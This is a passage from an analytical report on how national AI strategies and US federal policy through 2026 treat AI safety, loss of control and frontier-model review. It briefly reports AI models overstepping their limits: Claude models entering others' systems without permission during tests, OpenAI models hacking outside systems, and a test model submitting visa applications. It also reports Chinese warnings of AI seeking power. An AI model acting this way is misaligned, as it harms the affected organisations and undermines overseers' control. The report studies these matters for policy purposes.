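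The 31-strategy study split safety across several categories, so its counts cannot be added up to give a figure for safety. Every strategy covered human capital, meaning education and the recruitment of AI experts, while ethics, regulation and research each appeared in 24. (The paper gives these counts out of 34, apparently because the researchers made them before dropping three strategies that went beyond AI.) The researchers put unenforceable principles under ethics, risk assessment under regulation, and defence and cyber resilience under national security, which only eight strategies discussed. "Public safety" came under public services, where it meant AI that the state uses to protect people, not protection from AI. The sample is also old, since 17 of the strategies date from 2019 and the newest from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

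Singh and colleagues list the ten leading words for each topic in the national plans, and "safety" does not appear in any list. This is weak evidence that governments neglected safety, because the lists also omit "data", "research" and "technology", which national AI strategies can hardly avoid using. The lists evidently favour words that distinguish one group of countries from another, so a word can be missing because it is rare or because all the countries use it.

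When the researchers added 167 documents from ministries, agencies and commissions, words about harm became more prominent. "Bias" and "harm" were the top words in a topic that many countries shared. "Discrimination" appeared in Germany's main topic, and "attack" in Japan's and China's. Governments may therefore address safety more in their laws and guidelines than in their main strategies.

Antoine and Chalmers compared the content of passages instead of searching for keywords, so two countries could score alike even if they used different words. One of their two main measures is a scale from ethics and regulation to growth and innovation. Britain created one of the first AI safety institutes, but it falls in their growth-oriented group with the United States, Brazil and Bangladesh. A government that wants both fast growth and strict testing of frontier models has no obvious place on this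 scale.

### African strategies

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) does rate safety separately. It covers national strategies and policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union, all publicly available by mid-2026. (The introduction says twelve countries, but the results list 13.) It also covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. Nine countries appear in both sets.

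The researchers read each document in full and rated the strategies on four dimensions. Tone could be enthusiastic, instrumental (AI as a tool that needs managing) or cautious. Development emphasis measured how far a government presented AI as a source of economic growth and better public services. The safety rating covered risks, and framework depth covered institutions, monitoring and enforcement. The researchers also considered a topic model but decided that they had too few documents, in too many styles and languages, for reliable results.

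All 14 strategies rated high on development. Their safety ratings varied much more:

| Safety rating | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Six of the 13 countries (46 percent) rated low. Five of those six received the top rating for framework depth, which suggests that their governments had planned in some detail for other things. The depth scale may also have been too coarse, since every strategy except Mauritania's got the top rating.

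Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" safety, which concerns harms from existing systems, from "structural" safety, which concerns longer-term dangers. When the strategies discussed safety, they dealt overwhelmingly with proximate harms: disinformation, loss of privacy, biased algorithms, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks. Kenya's strategy identifies labour displacement, the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism" (roughly, foreign control over a country's data) as governance problems.

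These two categories don't correspond exactly to fairness-focused and catastrophe-focused safety. Proximate harms include fraud and election interference as well as bias. Structural dangers include AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people, but also the concentration of power in a few companies and the erosion of democracy. By that definition, Kenya's worry about platform power looks structural. The essay's conclusion that structural risks receive "no attention at all" is therefore too strong. Its findings section uses the more cautious phrase "little attention".

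The safety ratings also use a broad definition of safety. A note to the results defines it as the prominence of "ethical, governance, and risk-management concerns", so a long chapter on ethics could have raised a country's rating. Nigeria's high rating therefore does not mean that the country would test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

In the speeches and statements, every country again rated high on development except Morocco, which rated medium. Four of the ten countries rated low on safety: Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda. Ethiopia's strategy had rated medium-high on safety, but the country's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan group Ethiopia with the countries that focus on adoption and growth, which fits its speeches better than its strategy.

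The sample is small and the ratings depend on judgement. If another reader moved two of the six low-rated countries up to medium, the share rated low would fall from 46 to 31 percent. Researchers usually guard against this by having two people rate every document separately, then calculating how much more often they agree than they would by chance. Iluobe and Selvan report no such test. A second reader is more desirable here because they are also arguing for African governments to do more about safety, although that doesn't make their ratings wrong.

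Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample covers the governments most engaged with AI. Nobody has applied the same ratings to Europe, Asia or Latin America, so the result can't show that African governments neglect safety more than others. Iluobe and Selvan accept that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first, and they attribute this priority partly to urgent development needs.

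### How a word count misleads

Counting words avoids the problem of judgement, at least at first. Koundouri and colleagues counted ten keywords in official AI documents and divided each count by the length of the text. The rate for "safe" was 0.681 percent in Australia's documents, 0.513 percent in Britain's, 0.301 percent in America's and 0.035 percent in Japan's.

China's rate of 0.139 percent is less precise than it looks. All of China's figures are multiples of about 0.046 percent, which implies that "safe" occurred three times in a text of roughly 2,160 words. A fourth occurrence would have raised the rate by a third. The same calculation for Australia gives about 117 occurrences in some 17,000 words. Some of these may come from names such as the AI Safety Guardrails, a set of Australian guidelines, because each use of a title counts as a mention.

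A larger problem is that "safety", "safe" and "secure" can each mean different things within a strategy. A careful reader sorts each occurrence by meaning, then checks whether the government attaches a duty, a budget or a responsible body to it.

| Meaning | Example | Occurrences | With a duty, budget or body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining something | "secure investment in data centres" | 4 | 0 |
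| Protecting data and networks | "secure cloud services for ministries" | 5 | 2 |
| Using AI to reduce other dangers | "improve road safety" | 4 | 1 |
| General commitment | "safe and trustworthy AI" | 5 | 0 |
| Preventing harm from AI systems | "test diagnostic software for safety" | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **4** |

Suppose one government's strategy mentions safety 20 times, but its only safety provision is a duty to test diagnostic software before hospitals use it. None of the 20 mentions concerns loss of control. A second government's strategy orders its regulator to examine whether large models could help with biological weapons, but never uses any of the three words being counted. The second strategy scores zero on the count, even though it contains the stronger provision against catastrophe.

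Real documents have the same ambiguity about what safety means. Koundouri and colleagues listed content censorship and output monitoring as China's safety controls, and proposed protocols for ethical deployment as Canada's. A table would count both as safety, though they address very different concerns.

More sophisticated methods can hide a common word altogether. Bendob (2026), in *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries*, studied 11 Arab strategies with a formula called TF-IDF, which gives a term more weight if it is frequent in one document and less if it occurs in many. In the basic version, the weight is:

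frequency in the document × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the term)

If all 11 strategies mention safety, the second part of the formula is log(11 ÷ 11), which is zero, and "safety" gets no weight however often it occurs. Many programs adjust the formula to keep the weight above zero, but a term that appears in every strategy still gets less weight than an equally frequent term that appears in fewer. Bendob also grouped terms under the four headings of an International Monetary Fund index, which include regulation but not safety, and counted ethics as part of regulation. Terms about digital infrastructure ranked highest.

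Researchers can also use a language model to classify documents by meaning. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to American federal documents on 24 kinds of risk. A document got a 1 if it did not mention a risk, a 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 if it included clear measures and procedures. This is similar to the second step in the invented example because it separates documents that only mention a risk from those that include provisions to address it.

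*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the system's developers chose Claude after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small sample for testing 24 categories. MIT, whose researchers ran the project, warns that the model tends to flag risks that are not there when a document contains general language about governance. MIT's *AI Governance Map* advises against using the result for one category, "governance failure", because the model did not interpret the term accurately enough. Hung and colleagues still report 267 documents in that category, though under a rule that a document must explain how governance might fail.

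### Translation

The common Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). When a Chinese official writes about *anquan* in AI, a translator has to decide whether the subject is accidents, hackers, threats to the state or several of these. Two good translations of the same strategy can therefore use the word "safety" a different number of times. Spanish *seguridad* and German *Sicherheit* are ambiguous in the same way.

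In Koundouri and colleagues' figures for China, "secure" has a rate of zero. A search for "secure" does not find "security", because the spelling changes, so it would miss every reference to national security in an English translation. The zero therefore does not mean that the Chinese government ignored security.

Singh and colleagues used Google Translate and similar tools for strategies that were not in English. The software translated *ejes*, which governments use for the main lines of a plan, as "axis", and this became a leading word for Spain and much of Latin America. "Centre" and "programme" are prominent in several European and Commonwealth groups but not in the American one, so the model may have grouped some countries partly by British spelling.

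Leaving out strategies in other languages is no better. The 31-strategy study found 41 strategies and excluded seven because they had no English text, including those of Brazil, Italy and Poland. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute's tool for comparing strategies could process only English, according to *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing* (Yelizarova, 2022). Yelizarova describes the tool as a way to gain a surface-level understanding before reading the documents properly, and the same is true of most topic models. To tell which sense of a word like *anquan* is meant, someone who knows the language has to read the whole sentence.

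### Promises that exceed a state's capacity

Even when a strategy is translated correctly, the government may not keep its promises about safety. Iluobe and Selvan warn of an "abundance bias" in national strategies, because governments describe ambitions that they lack the staff or money to achieve soon. A country could therefore earn a high safety rating for institutions that do not yet exist.

Bendob found a similar gap in the Arab countries. Many of their strategies include ethical principles, but the countries score below world standards on the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness for AI. He recommends turning the principles into binding law and building institutions that can enforce them. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) finds notable differences in how well governments' objectives fit the instruments meant to achieve them. It gives its sample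 size only as "15-20" strategies, which is too vague to support a precise figure.

Singh and colleagues call national plans "performative" because governments write them for the international community as well as for officials at home. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, analysed 22 European strategies and spent six months observing three committees as they drafted such documents. The drafters deliberately used emotional language, setting fear against hope to create urgency. An alarming passage may therefore be an argument for moving faster, for instance when the fear is of falling behind other countries. A study that counts every mention of danger as concern for safety would misclassify such passages.

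National AI strategies can overstate or understate the safety provisions in force, and counting mentions of safety does not reveal which error is larger. Brookings rated each type of outcome by whether governments had stated it deliberately and whether other evidence supported it. For public services, democratic governments declared an intention that conditions in the country often did not support. For ethics and governance, there was supporting evidence in the country, but plans deliberately stated little about either.

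### Mentions of loss of control

The share of national strategies that mention existential risk or loss of control is unknown. Iluobe and Selvan's structural category includes a related danger, AI with goals harmful to people, but they do not report how many strategies mention that danger.

At least one national strategy, Britain's *National AI Strategy* of 2021, expressed concern about the control problem, the difficulty of keeping a very capable AI system under human control. A post on the forum GreaterWrong called it the first time its author had seen a government treat the problem as a matter of global security. The strategy was also in the 31-country sample, where it covered 11 of the 13 state functions, more than any other. None of those functions included concern about control, so the study's coding could not show the strategy's passage on catastrophic risk.

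Koundouri and colleagues found no mention of AGI in any of the official documents they examined from 11 countries and the European Union. But many of the documents were laws and guidelines, and a government can worry about losing control of AI without using the term AGI.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Hung and colleagues' 684 American federal documents, which date from January 2020 to January 2026. These are some of their counts, with each figure also given as a share of all 684:

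| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 (48.5%) | 73 (10.7%) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38.2%) | 71 (10.4%) |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 (5.8%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (12.7%) | 37 (5.4%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (5.6%) | 10 (1.5%) |

Few documents discussed loss of control, and only ten had detailed measures against it. Other catastrophic risks were more common, and more documents mentioned dangerous capabilities than unfair discrimination. Some of these figures may be too high because the model tends to overcount.

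The 5.6 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for national strategies, because the American collection includes proposed bills and agency rules, many of them on a single narrow subject. A strategy covers the whole field and has more room for a sentence about control, so the share among strategies could be higher even if governments gave control less thought. MIT also warns that patterns in its mostly American collection do not represent the rest of the world.

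A direct count would not be very difficult. A small team would first have to decide which document represents each country. It could then read the published strategies in their original languages, with two people recording each passage on loss of control and any measure attached to it.

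## How has the United States treated safety in its AI agenda?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the only recent American document that would count as a national strategy. Most federal policy on AI safety is in a series of executive orders, an unpublished framework for reviewing new models, and a voluntary accord with six companies. In January 2025 the government dropped its main reporting requirement for frontier developers, and no federal text since then has required a private developer to test a model before release. In 2026, however, officials set up a process for the government itself to review the most capable private models.

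### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023. It required any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the training run, the protection of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. By most estimates, no model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order.

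The order required developers to disclose information but not to take precautions, so a developer could still release a model after reporting that it had a dangerous ability. The order rested on the Defense Production Act, though, so companies could not refuse to report.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed another order, which called for an action plan and a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, according to notes in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift since then from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. That description fits the executive orders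 well but the Action Plan less well.

### The AI Action Plan

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), titled *Winning the Race*, opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race of the 1960s. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and its first recommendations are about removing regulations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) listed the administration's achievements in June 2026 and gave the plan one sentence, about "examining and removing onerous regulations".

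That summary leaves out several passages on safety. According to the plan, developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that DARPA, the military research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings to explain its outputs), methods for controlling AI systems and robustness against deliberate attacks. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

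Another passage recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks, including the risk that they could help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, would lead this work with the developers. It would also examine foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities.

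The plan's firmest safety measure applies to biology laboratories. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. This could stop someone from making a pathogen even if they had instructions from an AI model, and it does not depend on AI companies cooperating.

These passages cover more safety work aimed at preventing catastrophes than most of the African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan rated. The motive is mostly practical, since military commanders cannot rely on a system that behaves unpredictably, but the research would be useful whatever the motive. The plan's weakness is that it is mainly a list of tasks for federal agencies. It does not set a budget for the interpretability programme or a threshold for halting a model's release, and it does not require developers to submit models for testing.

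### Efforts to override state laws

While federal rules stayed voluntary, states such as California and New York passed binding ones. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order defines that policy as sustaining American dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework (Federal Register, 2025). A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges, and a lasting change would require Congress to act.

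The administration sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026. The White House (2026) framework would stop states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States also could not penalise a developer for a third party's crime involving its model. They would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and their control over zoning and their own use of AI.

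The framework offers almost nothing to replace the state rules it would remove, although there is a reasonable case for one national standard, because a developer trains a model once and then sells it in all 50 states. It recommends against any new federal body to regulate AI. On frontier models, it calls only for national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand them and make plans for "potential concerns". That provision appears in a list about communities and small businesses, alongside items on household electricity bills and scams against the elderly. If Congress had adopted the framework as written, the parts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act that govern frontier developers would probably have lapsed, and no federal duty would have replaced them.

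In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A large developer has its own reasons to want one set of rules, particularly rules it has already prepared for. Even so, the proposal would keep some binding duties, which the White House framework would not.

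### The order of June 2026

By May 2026 the White House was considering an order on testing powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute attributed the change to Anthropic's Mythos model, which it thought could have "wreaked havoc on the internet". According to *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the institute saw the news as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate".

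The order became weaker before Trump signed it. Earlier drafts asked developers for 90 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, the lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June asks for no more than 30 days.

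*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, mostly concerns defending government and private computer systems against hackers. Its section on frontier models gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

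A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The partners get the model early to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before criminals get it.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms. The period ends when the model is released to partners, and the public release may come later. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. If officials found during a review that a model could shut down a power grid, the order would give them no power to stop its release.

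Because the classified test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify under the order. The Action Plan called for broader testing that also covered biological, chemical and nuclear risks. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find the dangers. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about frontier models would attract spies and hackers. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for its part of the work.

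Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum on the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to adopt frontier models faster, but also to ensure that the systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That aim is stricter than the Pentagon's January strategy, which accepted imperfect alignment. It will make a difference only if someone tests models for those qualities before agencies use them.

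The government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June showed that, in practice, it could act much more forcefully than it had in its order that month. A developer considering declining a voluntary review would surely remember those restrictions.

### The unpublished review framework

Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed, including a source for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

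The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Nolan's source said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This gives reviewers a realistic version to test, but by then the company has spent most of the money and has a launch date to meet. Halfway through training, a serious fault would be cheaper to fix and a halt would be easier to accept.

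During the review, companies are to keep the model in a high-security environment that logs access in detail and limits use by their own employees. If companies comply, this may be the framework's most useful safety measure. Developers often use a new model internally for months before release, and most proposed regulations do not address that period. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the company's hacking incidents of 2026. But the restriction lasts at most 30 days and would not cover internal use before the review.

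Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That would exclude the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although Chinese developers were unlikely to submit them voluntarily. American open-weight developers would avoid the burden of a review, but customers may prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed. Smaller laboratories complain that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules in private and that the rules could entrench those firms' products.

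Critics with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook only tech companies can read "doesn't work". Adam Thierer, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both could be right, because a secret voluntary process can be too weak to stop a dangerous release and still give officials considerable informal power over companies that depend on their goodwill.

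Some evidence suggests that the reviews take place. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that officials had already reviewed top models from Anthropic and OpenAI and that Google had now joined them. Curi's sources said the Commerce Department managed the process, while Nolan had heard in August that officials from several agencies would run it. The government has not published what it tested for or found, so outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever changed a model.

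### "Super intelligence" in official language

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

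The change matters to anyone who studies or writes rules about extreme risks, because much of the writing on loss of control is about superintelligence in the usual sense. In federal usage, the term now covers even spam filters. Officials who want to discuss the original idea have to find another name for it, and researchers who search American documents for "super intelligence" will find hundreds of unrelated mentions.

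The government's websites continued to describe AI development as a race. The AI.gov page *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* repeats the Action Plan's opening with the new term inserted, describing "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". A newer site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, features the Genesis Mission, school education and a student competition on its home page. It briefly mentions "frontier security in 2026", but the three executive orders it highlights are about science, data centres and exports.

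### The accord with six companies

On the same day, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text fills one page, with a second for signatures.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

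1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
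4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking responds to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The fourth layer could help with this failure, because warnings that executives ignore would still reach the board.

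The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The table compares the accord with the two executive orders on the five conditions for safety provisions. The entries for the accord are based on press accounts of its terms.

| Condition | 2023 order (revoked) | June 2026 order and framework | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
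| Required testing | Duty to report test results, but not to run tests | Government tests models that developers volunteer | Voluntary promise to monitor capabilities and alignment |
| Threshold that stops work | None; 10²⁶ operations triggered reporting | None known; a classified threshold decides which models qualify | None reported |
| Person with power to stop | None | None | None reported; a board committee sees that problems get fixed |
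| Outside checks | Government received the results | Government access for up to 30 days | Independent auditor |
| Funded safety work | No set budget | No new money | An internal checking team, with no reported budget |

The accord covers more kinds of risk than the June order, and it is unusual for a president to ask companies in a signed text to monitor alignment. Outside checks are its strongest point, but the reported terms do not specify who chooses and pays the auditor, what access the auditor gets or whether anyone outside the company sees the findings. The government has no role in the four layers. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the board could still release the model without anyone breaking a rule.

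The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which seemed to imply that little more was needed. The accord is consistent with either view, since it states that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

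### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The director, Jay Clayton, is chair. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the trade commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

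The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, which ends on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), members agreed at the same meeting to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". The third could bring loss of control back into federal policy after the June order left it out, though its title is vague enough to cover many other issues.

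*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. That week, the leaders still warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In California, SB 53 makes reporting such incidents a legal duty. No statute backs the federal warning, so its force depends on what else the government could do to a company, such as cancel its contracts.

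The officials in charge disagree about how much oversight they want. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development, and they worry that regulation would protect the leading companies from competition. The smaller laboratories made a similar complaint about the review framework. Giving the incident reporting system to Michael is odd, since he is one of the officials most sceptical of regulation, but he may be well placed to persuade companies that reporting an incident won't lead to new rules.

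Kupor said there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on the need to win. They may agree on that goal and still disagree about whether a 30-day delay for testing counts as losing ground.

### Fixed rules and self-regulation

Kupor argues that AI changes too quickly for legislation. He told Axios that the worst approach would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that then has unintended consequences. The 10²⁶ threshold is a fair example. As training methods improve, developers can match an older model's abilities with far less computing, so a threshold that covers the right models one year may miss dangerous ones later.

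But the 2023 order addressed this by letting the Commerce Secretary revise the threshold. Trump's June order similarly leaves the definition of a covered model to the NSA. Congress could create a lasting duty to test frontier models and report incidents, and let an agency update the technical details. Kupor's argument is a good one against fixing numbers in a statute, but much weaker against requiring tests at all.

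He and other officials also argue that audits and reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of government oversight. If an auditor tells a board that its safety controls don't work and the company tells investors that they do, the investors can sue, which gives directors a reason to pay attention. However, securities law protects only investors, so it would not help the patients of a hospital that a rogue model shut down. It also works best for listed companies, which must disclose their risks in detail. At the time of the accord, Anthropic was still preparing to list its shares, and OpenAI had postponed its own listing. A company can also meet its duty to investors by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu.

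Clayton may go further and let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The United States already has such bodies in finance. One of them, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could draw on the companies' expertise and change its rules quickly, which would meet Kupor's objection. But stockbrokers have to obey their organisation because federal law requires them to belong to it. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave whenever a standard became inconvenient, and without a federal supervisor, the largest developers could write standards that suited themselves.

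Critics reply that under all these arrangements the government relies on companies to judge their own systems. The developer, which earns money from releasing a model, decides whether to submit it for review, runs the internal controls and, unless the terms change, hires the auditor. The reviews partly address this criticism because federal testers can independently assess a model's hacking ability. They would address more of it if they were mandatory and also covered biology and loss of control.

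Several bills would move in that direction. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The draft Great American AI Act, from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, includes security testing and transparency rules for frontier models. Trahan also sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. She told Fortune that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The NSA sets the threshold for review in secret, so neither Congress nor outside researchers can easily check whether it is appropriate. None of these bills had become law when the task force began its work in October.

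## How do China, Britain, the European Union and India treat safety?

Like the United States, these four governments put growth at the centre of their main AI plans and deal with safety mostly in other documents. Their legal requirements differ much more. Of the four, only the EU requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. China has many binding rules, but they mainly control what AI services may show the public. Britain runs one of the world's best-equipped government testing bodies, but no British law requires companies to cooperate with it. India relies mostly on voluntary guidelines, and its national programme allots about 0.2 percent of its budget to safety.

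### China's growth plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Its best-known goal is to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a safety goal for 2025, by which time China should have a first set of AI laws and ethical norms and the ability to assess and control AI risks. China has only partly met that goal. It regulates particular kinds of AI but still had no general AI law in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

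China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to bring AI into every part of the economy. The State Council wants AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A short passage on safety near the end lists opaque models, invented answers and algorithmic discrimination as risks, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

China's national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). Five-year plans cover all economic and social policy and shape budgets and officials' careers, so a mention in one matters more than a mention in most strategies. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a special issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. Most concern chips, data and the use of AI in fields from crop breeding to tourism.

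China's 15th Five-Year Plan includes a new mention of general AI. EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has the government "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The wording doesn't commit anyone to a date or method for building AGI, and the Chinese term can also mean simply AI with general uses, as *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out.

The plan says more about safety than its predecessor, which only briefly mentioned safety technology. It calls for stronger systems of algorithm registration and security assessment, and for managing risks throughout an AI system's life. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, it also endorses "sandbox regulation", in which companies try out new products under official supervision. But the only specific harms it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. According to *AI Safety in the 15th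 Five-Year Plan*, this general approach is sensible for a document that has to last five years. The disadvantage is that officials can carry out the whole programme without testing any model for dangerous abilities.

### The Chinese framework that names loss of control

The Chinese government's most detailed thinking about extreme risks is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The first version, from September 2024, warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with people for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the second version, a year later, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence.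 It also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. In a commentary on the regulator's website, the Shanghai researcher Wang Yingchun wrote that the aim included protecting humanity's long-term survival, China Daily (2025) reported.

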